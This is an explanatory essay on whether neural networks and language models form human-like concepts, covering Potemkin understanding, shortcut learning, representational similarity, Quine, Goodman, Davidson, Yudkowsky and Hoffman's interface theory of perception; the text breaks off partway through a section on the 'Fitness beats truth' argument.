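# Must artificial learners come to represent the world as humans do?

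## What it means for two learners to represent the world alike

People and artificial intelligence (AI) systems both learn from experience, and both can learn to tell a cat from a dog or to say what a promise is. But they learn in very different ways. It is an open question whether they form the same basic concepts, or whether an AI system can do well at such tasks while dividing up the world in a way that no person does.

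Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, learn from huge quantities of text to predict what comes next, and they answer many questions about cats and promises much as people do. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains why such answers are weaker evidence than they seem that the models represent the world as people do. An exam covers a tiny part of what one could ask about a concept, but it works on people because they misunderstand concepts in few and regular ways. For example, someone who believes that the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. Call the set of ways in which people may interpret a concept $F_h$, and the set for language models $F_l$. A few well-chosen questions can rule out every wrong member of $F_h$. They do the same for a language model if $F_l = F_h$,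 but we don't know whether the two sets match.

The same researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. After defining a concept correctly, they still failed 40% of the tasks that required them to produce or edit an example of it, and when judging whether an example fitted the concept, they made 55% as many errors as they would have by guessing. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about current systems, but the point about exams does not depend on them.

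### Representations, concepts and latent variables

A *representation* is an internal state of a learner that encodes something about its input or surroundings and contributes to later processing. In a neural network, the kind of program behind most current AI, it is usually a list of numbers. The network consists of layers, each of which takes in a list of numbers, combines them according to adjustable weights, and passes a new list to the next layer. If the input is a photograph, the lists in the middle layers are the network's representations of it. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) defines a representation as a function $f: \mathcal{X} \to \mathbb{R}^n$, which assigns a list of $n$ numbers to every possible input.

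Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, point out that machine learning researchers use "representation" for any internal encoding that helps a model do its task. Philosophers of mind usually require that a representation not only track some feature of the world but also play the right role in the system and have content, which means that it must be *about* something.

An *ontology* is the set of things, properties and relations into which a learner divides the world. The everyday human ontology includes things such as tables and people, properties such as colours, and relations such as "inside". A *concept* is a piece of an ontology. A learner that has a concept can sort cases, including new ones, by whether they fall under it.

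Many concepts concern things that nobody observes directly. A doctor observes a fever and a cough and infers an infection. Statisticians would call the infection a *latent variable*, an unobserved quantity included in a model to explain the observed data. A neural network can learn to encode latent variables without anyone specifying which ones, so it may develop an *alien representation*, one that guides its behaviour well but matches no human concept and is hard to translate into human concepts.

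### Red squares and blue circles

Suppose that two learners receive only two kinds of example, red squares with the label "yes" and blue circles with the label "no". One learner stores colour and answers yes to anything red. The other stores shape and answers yes to anything square. Both are right about every example, and they will go on being right about every further red square and blue circle. Then a red circle turns up. The colour learner answers yes, the shape learner answers no, and nothing in the data makes either of them wrong. (The philosophers Quine and Goodman built well-known puzzles on gaps of this kind.)

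Let $c$ be $+1$ for red and $-1$ for blue, and let $s$ be $+1$ for a square and $-1$ for a circle. The colour learner stores $c$ and the shape learner stores $s$. Throughout training $c = s$, so the two learners store the same numbers and give the same answers. They differ only on inputs that are *off-distribution*, that is, unlike the inputs from training, such as the red circle, which has $c = 1$ and $s = -1$.

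A learner's *inductive bias* is whatever makes it prefer one generalisation over another when the data allow both. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these data: go by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), or by location. People typically go by shape, but the network learned location, so its performance fell to chance once stars and moons could appear anywhere. The network was fully connected, meaning that every unit in a layer receives every number from the layer before. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over the image, could not have learned the location rule,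 so here the network's design determined which rules it could learn.

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, tested something very close to the red-square case. They generated images that combined ten shapes, ten colours and ten textures, and in some training sets they tied each shape to a single colour, so that either feature was enough to predict the label. After training, they checked how well a simple decoder could recover each feature from the network's inner layers. In AlexNet, an early image network, the decoder recovered colour almost perfectly and shape much less well. In some layers, it recovered shape less well than it did from an untrained network. When shape and texture were tied instead, the decoder recovered shape better than texture. Colour was also the easiest feature to decode from untrained networks, followed by shape and then texture, so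 the preference was at least partly present before training.

The photographic counterpart of the red circle is an image with the shape of one thing and the surface of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018) reports that people mostly classified such images by shape and standard convolutional networks by texture, although the networks relied less on texture when the images were plain silhouettes filled with a pattern. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) reports that the standard set of 1,280 such images separates shape from texture imperfectly. The exact scores are therefore doubtful, though the general contrast between people and networks is perhaps less so.

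### Four kinds of agreement

When someone claims that two learners "represent the world alike", they may have any of four things in mind:

1. **Outputs.** The learners give the same answers to the same inputs.
2. **Similarity structure.** They treat the same items as near to, or far from, one another. Researchers also speak of *representational similarity*, and they have many ways to measure it.
3. **Inner mechanism.** They reach their answers by the same steps.
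4. **Content.** Their internal states are about the same things.

Two learners can give the same outputs but have different similarity structures. Suppose one learner stores both numbers, $(c, s)$, another stores $(c, 10s)$, and both answer by $c$ alone. They give the same answer to every combination of colour and shape, including the red circle. In the first learner, a red square is at distance 2 from both a red circle and a blue square. In the second, the red square is still at distance 2 from the blue square but at distance 20 from the red circle, so this learner's internal states cluster by shape even though it answers by colour.

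Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, prove how far this freedom goes in a simple kind of network, which computes its output as $\hat{y} = W_2 W_1 x$. The input weights $W_1$ turn the input $x$ into a hidden list of numbers $h = W_1 x$, and the output weights $W_2$ turn $h$ into an answer. If $W_1$ is replaced by $QW_1$ and $W_2$ by $W_2Q^{-1}$, for any invertible matrix $Q$, the changes cancel and every answer stays the same, but the hidden list becomes $Qh$. If the columns of $H$ are the original hidden lists for a set of items, the table of similarities between the items changes from $H^\top H$ to $H^\top Q^\top Q H$. The two tables generally differ unless $Q$ only rotates or reflects. Braun and colleagues used this freedom to build a network that solves its task perfectly while the hidden lists for the items, when plotted, form the shape of an elephant.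 They then altered a more realistic network for recognising handwritten digits so that its hidden activity looked like a picture of two elephants, without changing how it classified any training image.

Braun and colleagues' proofs leave aside how a network arrives at a given solution, and ordinary training may well favour some solutions over others, so one may object that it would never produce an elephant. They also showed that, in the simple network, requiring robustness to noise in the weights narrows the choice to solutions whose similarity structure the training data fix completely. Good performance on new data and robustness to noise in the inputs do not narrow it. However, Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, show that when the inputs have symmetries, a standard training method can by itself make representations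 drift, and their similarity structure drifts too. So when two networks have similar outputs, any likeness in their similarity structure still needs a separate explanation.

Having the same similarity structure does not guarantee a shared mechanism either. A learner that stores $(c, s)$ and answers by $s$ has exactly the same similarity structure as one that stores $(c, s)$ and answers by $c$, yet they disagree about the red circle. Even if their outputs also agree, one learner might work out colour and shape from the image while another looks up the four possible items in a memorised table. In *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of the measures in use, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) conclude that one generally cannot expect similar outputs and similar representations to go together. They do allow that if two networks clearly differ in their outputs, their representations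 must differ at some layer, unless the difference arises wholly in the final classification step.

*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that shows how misleading similarity can be about mechanism. A small network learned to report two yes-or-no features of its input, one easy to compute and one hard, and it reported both without error on new data. In the layer just before the answer, the easy feature accounted for more than half of the variation in activity and the hard feature for about 5%. When the researchers compared similarity structures, this network closely resembled one that computed only the easy feature and looked very unlike one that computed only the hard feature, though it did the hard task just as reliably. Lampinen and colleagues take as the extreme case homomorphic encryption, a technique for calculating on scrambled data without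 unscrambling them. The visible pattern of states then reveals almost nothing about the calculation.

Content is the most contested of the four. Landau and Keren start from a problem that the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised. Suppose that some internal state occurs whenever a dog is in view, and also now and then when a horse is in view in bad light. Why does the state then misrepresent the horse as a dog, rather than correctly represent it as "a dog, or a horse in bad light"? Correlation can't settle this, because the state correlates with both contents. An influential reply, teleosemantics, holds that a state is about whatever it has the function of indicating, and that it gets this function from evolution or a history of successful use.

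If that is right, even two learners with identical mechanisms may have states with different content. Suppose an exact copy of the colour learner worked on a fruit line, where red goes with ripeness and packers use its "yes" to decide what to ship. In time its state might come to mean "ripe", with no change in the wiring. Philosophers who think that inner organisation alone determines content would deny this. Philosophers also disagree about Donald Davidson's "Swampman", a molecule-for-molecule copy of a person created by a chance lightning strike, because he has the person's organisation without the person's history. On Landau and Keren's account, Nicholas Shea offers a compromise in which Swampman's states have no settled content at first but acquire it as he learns from success and failure. Artificial systems might then be able to acquire content in the same way.

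For language models, this is a dispute about *grounding*, the connection between a symbol or internal state and the thing in the world it is about. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) distinguishes five notions of grounding, two of which match the distinction here. Relational grounding concerns how a system's states relate to one another, and referential grounding concerns whether they connect to things outside the system. Even if a model places "dog" near "wolf" and far from "teapot", as people do, its "dog" state may not be about dogs. The paper argues that adding images or a robot body is neither necessary nor sufficient for referential grounding.

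### How people and machines come by their concepts

Evolution built the human brain, and some psychologists think infants have core knowledge of objects, agents, number and space. A child's body then determines what the child experiences, such as reaching, dropping things, falling over and getting hungry. Throughout childhood, other people name things and correct mistakes in a language that already contains their society's concepts. Engineers, by contrast, choose a neural network's architecture (the layout of its layers and connections), its dataset, and its objective, a score that training improves by adjusting the weights. A plain language model learns only from text and never deals with the things the text describes, though many newer systems also take in images. The two kinds of learning are not wholly separate, since people wrote the text. Huh and colleagues also observe that image networks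 train on much the same tasks that human vision evolved to do, such as detecting objects and separating them from their background. They concede that developers often try to imitate human performance, which could make AI systems human-like even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

### Five views and four disputes

There are five views on what to expect from learners with such different histories. The first is that a trained system may well form concepts foreign to us, because many ways of dividing up the world can serve the same objective. The second is that human perception may itself be inaccurate, because natural selection tunes it to what is useful to an organism, and what is useful need not be true. The third is that any capable learner will find the structure of the world itself. The fourth is that learners will agree only as far as they share data and pressures, such as the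 range of tasks they must perform. The fifth is that human concepts need innate foundations or a body, so a system with neither would lack those concepts however well it used the words.

The views differ on four points. The evolutionary argument depends on whether selection for usefulness leads to *veridical* perception, meaning perception that matches the relevant structure of the world. Researchers also disagree about whether AI models become more alike internally as they grow more capable. Even if they do, they might be converging on something other than human concepts, so a match between machine concepts and ours needs separate evidence. Finally, the elephant-shaped network proves that systems can perform equally well but work differently inside, and researchers disagree about how often ordinary training produces such differences.

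## The view that trained systems may form concepts foreign to us

In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Timo Freiesleben (2023), of the University of Tübingen, judges it likely that neural networks learn some human concepts and some non-human ones. Many machine learning researchers assume that a network that can do a human task must have learned the concepts people use for it. On this reasoning, because people see images as made up of objects and treat sentences as following grammatical rules, networks that classify images and write sentences must have found the same objects and rules. Freiesleben thinks this goes too far, since a network could tell sweaters from shoes by many different features.

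A stronger version of this view expects trained systems to form mostly foreign concepts. Its proponents hold that success at a task does little to determine which concepts a system uses, and that nothing else about an artificial learner makes it more likely to form human ones. Two thought experiments from twentieth-century philosophy support the claim that evidence does not determine which concepts to use.

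### Quine's "gavagai"

In *Word and Object* (1960), the philosopher W. V. O. Quine imagines a linguist among speakers of a language that nobody has translated. A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "gavagai". The linguist guesses that this means "rabbit", and tests the guess by asking "Gavagai?" in many situations and noting when speakers agree. Suppose they agree exactly when a rabbit is in view.

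That record fits "rabbit", "undetached rabbit part" and "rabbit stage" (a brief slice of a rabbit's life) equally well. Wherever there is a rabbit, there are also undetached rabbit parts and rabbit stages, so pointing at one means pointing at the others.

The linguist could point at the ear, then at the foot, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. The answer should be yes if the word means "rabbit" and no if it means "rabbit part". But the linguist has to ask in the speakers' language, and so must already know which of their expressions means "is the same as". The evidence for that translation is of the same kind as the evidence for translating "gavagai". The expression might instead mean "belongs to the same rabbit as", and then someone talking about rabbit parts would also answer yes. However the linguist changes the translation of "gavagai", they can adjust the translation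 of other expressions so that the whole still fits what speakers say.

Quine concludes that two translation manuals could fit everything the speakers are disposed to say and still disagree about what the speakers are talking about. He also thinks no further fact makes one manual right. This is the *indeterminacy of translation*. In practice the linguist will choose "rabbit", but Quine attributes this to the linguist's own habit of picking out whole, lasting objects.

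The same goes for a network with an internal state that is active exactly when a picture contains a rabbit. However, Quine's rival ontologies never lead to different behaviour, so it isn't obvious why anyone should worry about them. His example also gives the linguist too many good translations, whereas a wholly alien ontology would have none. (One recent answer to Quine appeals to "natural latents", variables that the structure of the world would lead different learners to share.)

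### Goodman's "grue"

Nelson Goodman's puzzle, from *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), is more troubling because its rival concepts eventually give different predictions. Pick some future time $t$, and let $E(x)$ mean that someone examines $x$ before $t$. Goodman defines a new colour word:

$$\text{grue}(x) \iff \big(E(x) \text{ and } x \text{ is green}\big) \text{ or } \big(\text{not } E(x) \text{ and } x \text{ is blue}\big)$$

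Every emerald examined so far is green and, since $t$ is still to come, also grue. So "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" have the same instances in their favour and no counterexamples. But the first implies that an emerald first examined after $t$ will be green, while the second implies that it will be blue.

Most people respond that "grue" is an artificial word, because its definition mentions a time. Goodman replies by defining "bleen", which applies to blue things examined before $t$ and to green things not examined before $t$. A speaker who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to explain "green" as "grue if examined before $t$, and otherwise bleen", so to this speaker "green" is the word whose definition mentions a time. Which concept looks simple therefore depends on which concepts one starts with.

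This is the same gap as the one between the colour learner and the shape learner, but it is harder to close. A single red circle would settle whether to go by colour or shape, but no finite body of evidence, however varied, can rule out every grue-like rule, because all the evidence so far will always share some condition.

Goodman answers that we prefer "green" because it is better *entrenched*, meaning that people have used it in many past predictions, while nobody has used "grue". Quine's answer, as Freiesleben notes, is that humans have an innate capacity to judge which things are similar. Both answers explain the preference by the learner's past rather than by the emeralds, so the puzzle supports the case that artificial networks, which don't share our ancestry, may form foreign concepts. But if Goodman is right about entrenchment, a language model falls somewhere between humans and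 a learner with no human past, since the text it learns from is full of our entrenched words.

Neither puzzle shows that ordinary training produces grue-like concepts. They show that if it doesn't, something besides the data must be responsible.

### The breadth of possible minds

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubts that training would give an AI system human preferences. In a 2008 book chapter on AI and global risk, he asked readers to picture a map of all possible minds, with every human mind inside one tiny circle. People share a brain design, even though they seem very different from one another. A mind built in some other way could lie almost anywhere on the map.

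In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky writes that an AI "doesn't have thoughts built up from the same concepts you use". His example is GPT-3, a language model from 2020. Nobody can interpret the numbers that make up the model, and he thinks that someone who could would very likely find contents that translate badly into human thought.

He asserts this more than he argues for it. Still, other items on the list can serve as premises:

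1. Training scores what a system does. Nobody knows a general way to put a chosen inner property into a system, or to verify that it is there.
2. Words expose only an outer layer of human thought. The processes underneath are in no dataset, so a system can't learn them by direct imitation.
3. A system that predicts people's words very well must therefore have worked people out with some machinery of its own.

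If most of the mechanisms a trained system could have are unlike ours, it seems to follow that its concepts will be unlike ours too.

The map doesn't show which inner arrangements training is likely to produce. Suppose that a million arrangements would do some task equally well and that ten of them are human-like. The chance of a human-like result is ten in a million only if training is equally likely to produce any of the million. It isn't, because every network has inductive biases that make some arrangements more likely than others. For example, the network that told stars from moons by their location learned a rule that people would not have chosen, partly because of its design. The range of possible arrangements therefore matters much less than which ones training tends to produce.

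*AGI Ruin* also contains a point that counts against its conclusion. Yudkowsky thinks there is something like a single right answer about what a system's surroundings are like. False beliefs lead to bad predictions, and training corrects those beliefs, though he thinks goals are not corrected in this way. If training corrects a system's beliefs, one might expect it to correct the concepts in them too. A defender of Yudkowsky could answer with Quine's example, in which speakers who think in terms of rabbit stages make the same predictions as speakers who think in terms of rabbits. But foreign concepts of that kind would be harmless, and Yudkowsky's argument depends on concepts that are foreign in ways that matter.

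Yudkowsky and Nate Soares returned to the subject in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In its online supplement, *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?* responds to the idea that a system trained on human writing will become humanlike internally. They imagine an actress who learns to predict each of the drunks in a particular bar without getting drunk herself. If someone kept adjusting her brain to improve her predictions, the adjustments would steer her away from drunkenness, because being drunk would make her start to confuse one drunk with another.

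People can often predict what an angry friend will do by becoming a little angry themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares think this works only because the two brains have the same basic structure. A language model starts out nothing like a person, so it cannot predict people this way. They also point out that newer models train on more than human text, including computer-generated maths problems that the models must solve correctly.

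The example of the actress is a good answer to anyone who infers that a model feels angry because it writes angrily, but it gives much weaker support to the view that models form foreign concepts. To predict the drunks, she needs to know who Alice is and what slurring is, and she probably needs the concept of being drunk. She has all the ordinary human concepts. The example shows that a predictor need not be in the states it predicts, but not whether it represents those states with concepts like ours.

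### Senses of "alien"

So far "alien" has had several meanings. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, an essay from the University of Chicago, helps to separate them by describing three routes to alien concepts, each leading to concepts that are alien in a different sense. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system with roughly human breadth of ability or more.)

One argument for this view is that reality does not determine how it should be divided up, and that our divisions reflect human needs and brains. A system without those needs might divide things differently and be no more right or wrong than we are. Its concepts would be alien because they are *different from ours*, as "grue" is.

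A trained system may also find concepts that nobody has yet thought of and that are better for its task. These concepts would be alien because they are more advanced than ours. Developing new concepts takes computing power, and using them may too. For example, it takes far more calculation to find the path of a cannonball from quantum mechanics than from classical mechanics. But new concepts can also save effort, as when a mathematician recognises an unfamiliar problem as a case of a structure she already knows how to handle.

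Finally, the world may be very unlike our picture of it. If the truth strongly influences what learners represent, then as a system models the world better, its concepts will move further from ours and be truer than ours. Two advanced systems might then agree with each other but not with any human. This route assumes that reality favours some concepts over others, which the first route denies.

The Chicago essay also distinguishes between kinds of concept, which seems right. For things that people perceive, such as dogs, chairs and colours, it doubts that more capable systems' concepts will diverge from ours. A weak system may identify dogs by a confused mixture of cues, and a stronger one by features closer to those that people use. After that, there may be no better way to identify them. This claim applies to systems that already pick out the same things as we do, and it doesn't imply that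 every system will do so.

Theoretical concepts have changed more than everyday ones. Since the ancient Greeks, people have replaced their basic concepts of physics several times but have hardly changed their concept of a dog. The author therefore thinks it very likely that a system more capable than people would keep replacing the concepts of physics.

People also make up specialised concepts for a purpose. Nobody looking at a piece of carved wood would form the concept of a pawn without first knowing the game of chess. A system that works in fields where people have never worked may need many such concepts.

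The essay also raises the possibility that a system might think in ways "incommensurable" with ours, which is a much stronger claim. A physicist sent back to the year 500 with a crate of electronics would struggle to explain them, but people would have no special difficulty understanding most of what she said about tables, weather and food. If a system's concepts were incommensurable with ours, we would have no common ground from which to start an explanation.

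### Davidson's objection

Donald Davidson argued that this strongest claim makes no sense. His target, in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1973), is the idea that different people or cultures could organise experience through entirely different systems of categories, or *conceptual schemes*. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. **Schemes go with languages.** If two languages are translatable into each other, their speakers can share a scheme. So a different scheme requires a failure of translation.
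2. **An untranslatable language needs some other mark of being a language.** Otherwise we have no reason to think that the supposed speakers are speaking. The usual suggestions are that a language organises the world (or experience), or that it fits the world (or experience).
3. **Organising requires familiar things to organise.** Nobody can organise a closet except by arranging the shoes and shirts in it. If a language organises experience, then experience must come in pieces, such as losing a button or feeling warm, and a language that deals with those pieces is a lot like ours.
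4. **Fitting all the evidence just means being true.** A theory that fits all possible evidence, past and future, is a true theory. A scheme different from ours would then have to be, in Davidson's phrase, "largely true but not translatable".
5. **We don't understand truth in a language apart from translation.** Davidson relies here on the logician Alfred Tarski. A good theory of truth for German must imply statements such as "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if snow is white". The right-hand side translates the German sentence into the language of the theory. With no translation, there is nothing to put there.

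So, Davidson concludes, we can't make sense of a scheme that is wholly untranslatable.

One might try to reach such a scheme by small steps. Suppose we can translate Saturnian and Saturnians can translate Plutonian, but we can't translate Plutonian. Davidson asks how we would know that the Saturnians were translating anything. If one of them seemed to tell us so, we would have to wonder whether we had understood correctly.

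Davidson treats partial failure of translation separately. Suppose a ketch, a two-masted sailing boat, goes by and a friend says, "Look at that handsome yawl." Either she has mistaken the boat for a yawl, a similar type, or she uses the word "yawl" for ketches. To decide, we weigh what she probably believes against what she probably means, and we can do this only because we agree with her about nearly everything else. With a complete stranger, we must begin by assuming that most of the stranger's beliefs are true by our standards. Philosophers call this the *principle of charity*. For Davidson it is a precondition of understanding anybody, so interpretation could never show that someone's concepts are radically different from ours.

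But he allows for local differences. One language may have a word with no equivalent in another, and if most of the translation works, we can say clearly where it fails. In these cases, he thinks, we don't have to say that the difference lies in concepts rather than beliefs.

Davidson denies that his argument shows all speakers to share a single scheme. If we can't make sense of schemes being different, he argues, we can't make sense of their being one either. He also doesn't think that shared words prove shared concepts. He imagines ordering someone to stop talking about emotions and thoughts and to talk about bodily states instead. The person might obey but use the new words just as they had used the old ones. Similarly, a language model's ability to talk about promises in fluent English doesn't prove that it shares our concept of a promise.

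It is also unclear how far Davidson's argument, which is about speakers, applies to the inside of a neural network. He thinks we can't credit anyone with complex beliefs unless we can translate what they say. If some state of a network could not be translated at all, he would presumably refuse to call it a concept. But the state could still guide what the network does, so it would still count as an alien representation, and refusing to call it a concept would not make it any easier to understand.

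### Nagel's reply

In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Thomas Nagel objects to the thesis that whatever exists must be something we could conceive of, and he reads Davidson's remarks on truth and translation as a version of it. Terence Rajivan Edward (2009) reconstructs the dispute in *Nagel on Conceivability*. Nagel imagines people whose mental age never gets past nine. They will never grasp some truths that we can, for instance in mathematics. If there were beings who stood to us as we stand to these people, it seems that they could grasp truths that we never will. If one of the permanent nine-year-olds argued that nothing could be beyond the understanding of people like himself, he would be wrong, so we should distrust the same argument when we make it ourselves.

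Edward thinks that this doesn't refute Davidson. Nagel explains why it is natural to believe in truths beyond our understanding, but he never discusses Davidson's actual reason for tying truth to translation, which is the appeal to Tarski. Edward also thinks that Davidson can accept Nagel's conclusion. He imagines a child who knows the rules of chess and sees a player resign. The players explain that the winner could have forced checkmate in four moves, and they demonstrate it on the board. The child knows all the words and concepts involved but still can't follow the explanation. So a statement can be fully translatable into a person's language and still be beyond their understanding. Superior beings might say things that translate fully into English but that no English speaker could follow.

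Nagel still seems right that more may exist than we can translate into our own terms. But his example of people who never develop mentally past the age of nine does not support the view that some minds are wholly incommensurable with ours. These people share many of our concepts and can talk with us about dinner, rain and dogs. We can understand nearly everything they say, and they have plenty of evidence that we are saying something meaningful even when they can't follow us. If superhuman minds stand to us as we stand to these people, the conceptual gap is large in some areas and absent in others.

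### How far translation can fail

Davidson's argument largely defeats the idea that a trained system might share nothing with us. Anyone who claimed that a system had a conceptual scheme entirely unlike ours would need evidence that it had a scheme at all, and we would have to be able to interpret that evidence. Quine, whom Davidson is partly criticising, had already remarked that in understanding foreign sentences we are "bound to adapt any alien pattern to our own". Yudkowsky's phrase about translating badly avoids the objection, since a bad translation is still a translation. He claims more when he calls AI "utterly alien", and he gives no argument that would answer Davidson's.

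Trained systems may still be alien in a partial and local sense, sharing most of our everyday concepts but having others, in particular areas, that we lack. Some of these other concepts may also be very hard to translate. "Grue" is foreign to everyone, yet one line of English defines it. Other concepts could need far longer definitions. Suppose that people describe some kind of case with $n$ yes-or-no features, and that a system's concept is a rule that gives a yes or a no for each combination of them. A table with $2^n$ lines, one for each combination, always translates the concept into human terms. With 30 features, the table has more than a billion lines. Some rules have much shorter descriptions, but there are $2^{2^n}$ possible rules and far fewer short descriptions, so most rules have no translation much shorter than the table. Real networks do not pick rules at random and may well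 favour simpler ones, so the calculation shows how long a translation could have to be but does not estimate the length for any actual system.

Which concepts count as "alien" in this sense also changes over time. Freiesleben counts a concept as human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it. By this standard, "smartphone" was not a human concept a hundred years ago, and some concepts that hunters had 100,000 years ago may no longer be human. If a network picks up a useful pattern that nobody has noticed, its concept is foreign only until someone learns it. Some concepts might stay foreign permanently because no person could learn them even with a full translation, just as the child at the chessboard never sees why the player resigned.

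## The view that perception is tuned to usefulness, not truth

Donald Hoffman, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, Irvine, argues that natural selection tuned our perception to what helps us survive and reproduce, and that this is very different from tuning it to the truth. He doubts that the human way of dividing up the world has any special claim to be correct, though people who worry that a trained system will divide it up differently usually take the human way as the standard.

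Most vision scientists think evolution should have made perception broadly accurate, because an animal that sees a cliff where there is one should outlive an animal that doesn't. *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness* (Prakash, Fields, Hoffman and colleagues, 2020) quotes the psychologist Stephen Palmer's view that visual perception "is useful only if it is reasonably accurate". Everyone accepts that perception has a limited range, since we see only a narrow band of light, for example. Hoffman's group makes the much stronger claim that perception isn't accurate even within that range.

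### Percepts as desktop icons

Hoffman's *interface theory of perception* compares perception to a computer desktop. A text file may appear as a blue rectangle in the corner of the screen, but the file itself is not blue, rectangular or in the corner of the computer. The icon is useful because dragging it to the bin deletes the file, even if the user knows nothing about the circuits and voltages involved. In Hoffman's view, space and time are our desktop and physical objects are the icons on it. The apple we see is something our perceptual system has constructed to help us decide what to eat, and it resembles whatever is really there no more than the blue rectangle resembles the circuits.

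*Objects of consciousness*, a 2014 paper by Hoffman and Chetan Prakash, argues that we must take our percepts seriously but needn't take them literally. This is its answer to the objection that anyone who thinks a snake is only an icon should be willing to pick one up. A user who carelessly drags a file's blue icon to the bin may lose weeks of work, even though the file itself isn't blue. Hoffman and Prakash accept that icons carry information about fitness, and that fitness can count as an aspect of objective reality, so on their theory percepts depend on the world and aren't arbitrary.

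The theory requires a new definition of illusion. An illusion is usually defined as a percept that doesn't match reality, which would make every percept an illusion if Hoffman is right. He proposes instead that an illusion is a percept that fails to guide useful behaviour. A line drawing of a cube is an illusion because we see a solid shape that we could normally grasp but here can't. Male jewel beetles of one Australian species try to mate with brown beer bottles, because a glossy, dimpled, brown surface was a reliable sign of a female until people started throwing bottles away.

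According to Hoffman, an organism that perceives the world badly can still act successfully in it, because it only has to learn which percepts follow which actions. An action changes the world in a way the organism never perceives, and the changed world then produces a new percept. The organism can learn the link between the action and the new percept without knowing anything about the change in the world.

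### The evolutionary games

The theory rests on a *fitness function*, which measures how much each state of the world is worth to an organism, given its condition and what it is doing. Eucalyptus leaves feed a hungry koala but poison a hungry person, and they are worth nothing to either when it has eaten and is looking for a mate. For a given organism, condition and kind of action, the function $f$ assigns a payoff $f(w)$ to each state of the world $w$.

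Prakash and colleagues give the example of imaginary creatures called kritres, which eat stuph and see only two shades, light grey and dark grey. One kind sees light grey when there is a lot of stuph and dark grey when there is little. Its percepts preserve the order of the quantities, so they count as veridical. The other kind sees light grey when there is a medium amount and dark grey when there is a lot or a little.

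Some made-up numbers show which kind does better. Suppose that a patch is equally likely to hold any quantity from 0 to 100, and that the payoff is 50 at a quantity of 50 and falls steadily to 0 at either end. Each kritre chooses between two patches, prefers light grey, and picks at random if both look the same. For the kritre that sees quantity, light patches hold 50 to 100 and dark ones 0 to 50. Both shades have an average payoff of 25, so its eyesight is useless and it earns 25 on average. For the other kritre, light patches hold 25 to 75 and have an average payoff of 37.5, while dark ones have an average of 12.5. At least one of the two patches looks light three times out of four, so this kritre earns

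$$\tfrac{3}{4}\times 37.5+\tfrac{1}{4}\times 12.5=31.25.$$

If the payoff instead rises steadily from 0 to 50 as the quantity goes from 0 to 100, the results swap over:

| | Payoff peaks in the middle | Payoff rises steadily |
|---|---|---|
| Kritre that sees quantity | 25 | 31.25 |
| Kritre that sees the middle range | 31.25 | 25 |

Seeing quantity works well when quantity and payoff rise together. Otherwise it is better to see payoff, though how much better depends on how coarse the percepts are. If each kritre sees four shades and payoff peaks in the middle of the range, a kritre that sees quantity gets a payoff of 31.25 and one that sees payoff gets about 32.8. The gap is small because four shades are enough for the first kritre to tell the middle half of the range from the rest.

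Hoffman expects payoffs that peak in the middle to be very common, because living things have to keep many quantities within narrow limits. Too little or too much water, salt or oxygen kills an animal.

His group models evolution with games in which organisms with different ways of perceiving take turns choosing territories, and payoffs count as offspring. If $s_i$ is the share of the population that uses strategy $i$, $\pi_i$ is that strategy's average payoff and $\bar\pi$ is the population's average payoff, the share changes at the rate $\dot{s}_i = s_i(\pi_i-\bar\pi)$. A strategy that always earns more than its rival therefore takes over. In the group's simulations, strategies tuned to payoff routinely drove those tuned to quantity to extinction, unless payoff rose or fell steadily with quantity. Mark et al. (2010), who ran early games of this kind, add that an interface can also save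 time and energy, because an organism that ignores most of the world has less information to process.

Justin Mark later let perception evolve. His simulated robots gathered drink cans on a grid where each square could hold up to ten cans. A robot scored most for a square with five cans and nothing for a square with none or ten. The robots couldn't see how many cans a square held, only whether it looked red or green, and eleven of their genes determined which colour each number of cans produced. The colours were random at first. After 500 generations, the skilled robots all saw squares with 0, 1, 9 or 10 cans in one colour and all other squares in the other. Some used red for the low-scoring squares and some used green. None used one colour for 0 to 5 cans and the other for 6 to 10, which would have given them the most information about quantity.

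### Truth and Fitness-only

Simulations cover only the cases that somebody runs, so Hoffman's group looked for a general proof. Prakash, Stephens and colleagues, in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, which they circulated as a preprint in 2017, compare two ways of choosing between territories or foods. The organism never observes the true state $w$ of a food. It receives a sensory state $x$ from a finite set $X$. It knows its fitness function, how common each state of the world is, and how likely each state of the world is to produce each sensory state. From these it can calculate, by Bayes' rule, the probability of each state of the world given what it senses:

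$$P(w\mid x)=\frac{P(x\mid w)\,P(w)}{P(x)}.$$

An organism that uses the *Truth* strategy finds the most probable state of the world for each sensory state available to it. It then chooses the sensory state whose most probable world state has the highest fitness. The name reflects a standard approach in vision science, which treats seeing as working out the scene most likely to have produced an image.

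An organism that uses the *Fitness-only* strategy never settles on a best guess. It calculates the expected fitness of each sensory state,

$$F(x)=\sum_{w} f(w)\,P(w\mid x),$$

and chooses the one with the highest value. Both organisms receive the same sensory states, so they differ only in how they rank them. In this respect the theorem is unlike the games, where the percepts themselves differ.

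The preprint gives a small example with three foods and two sensory states:

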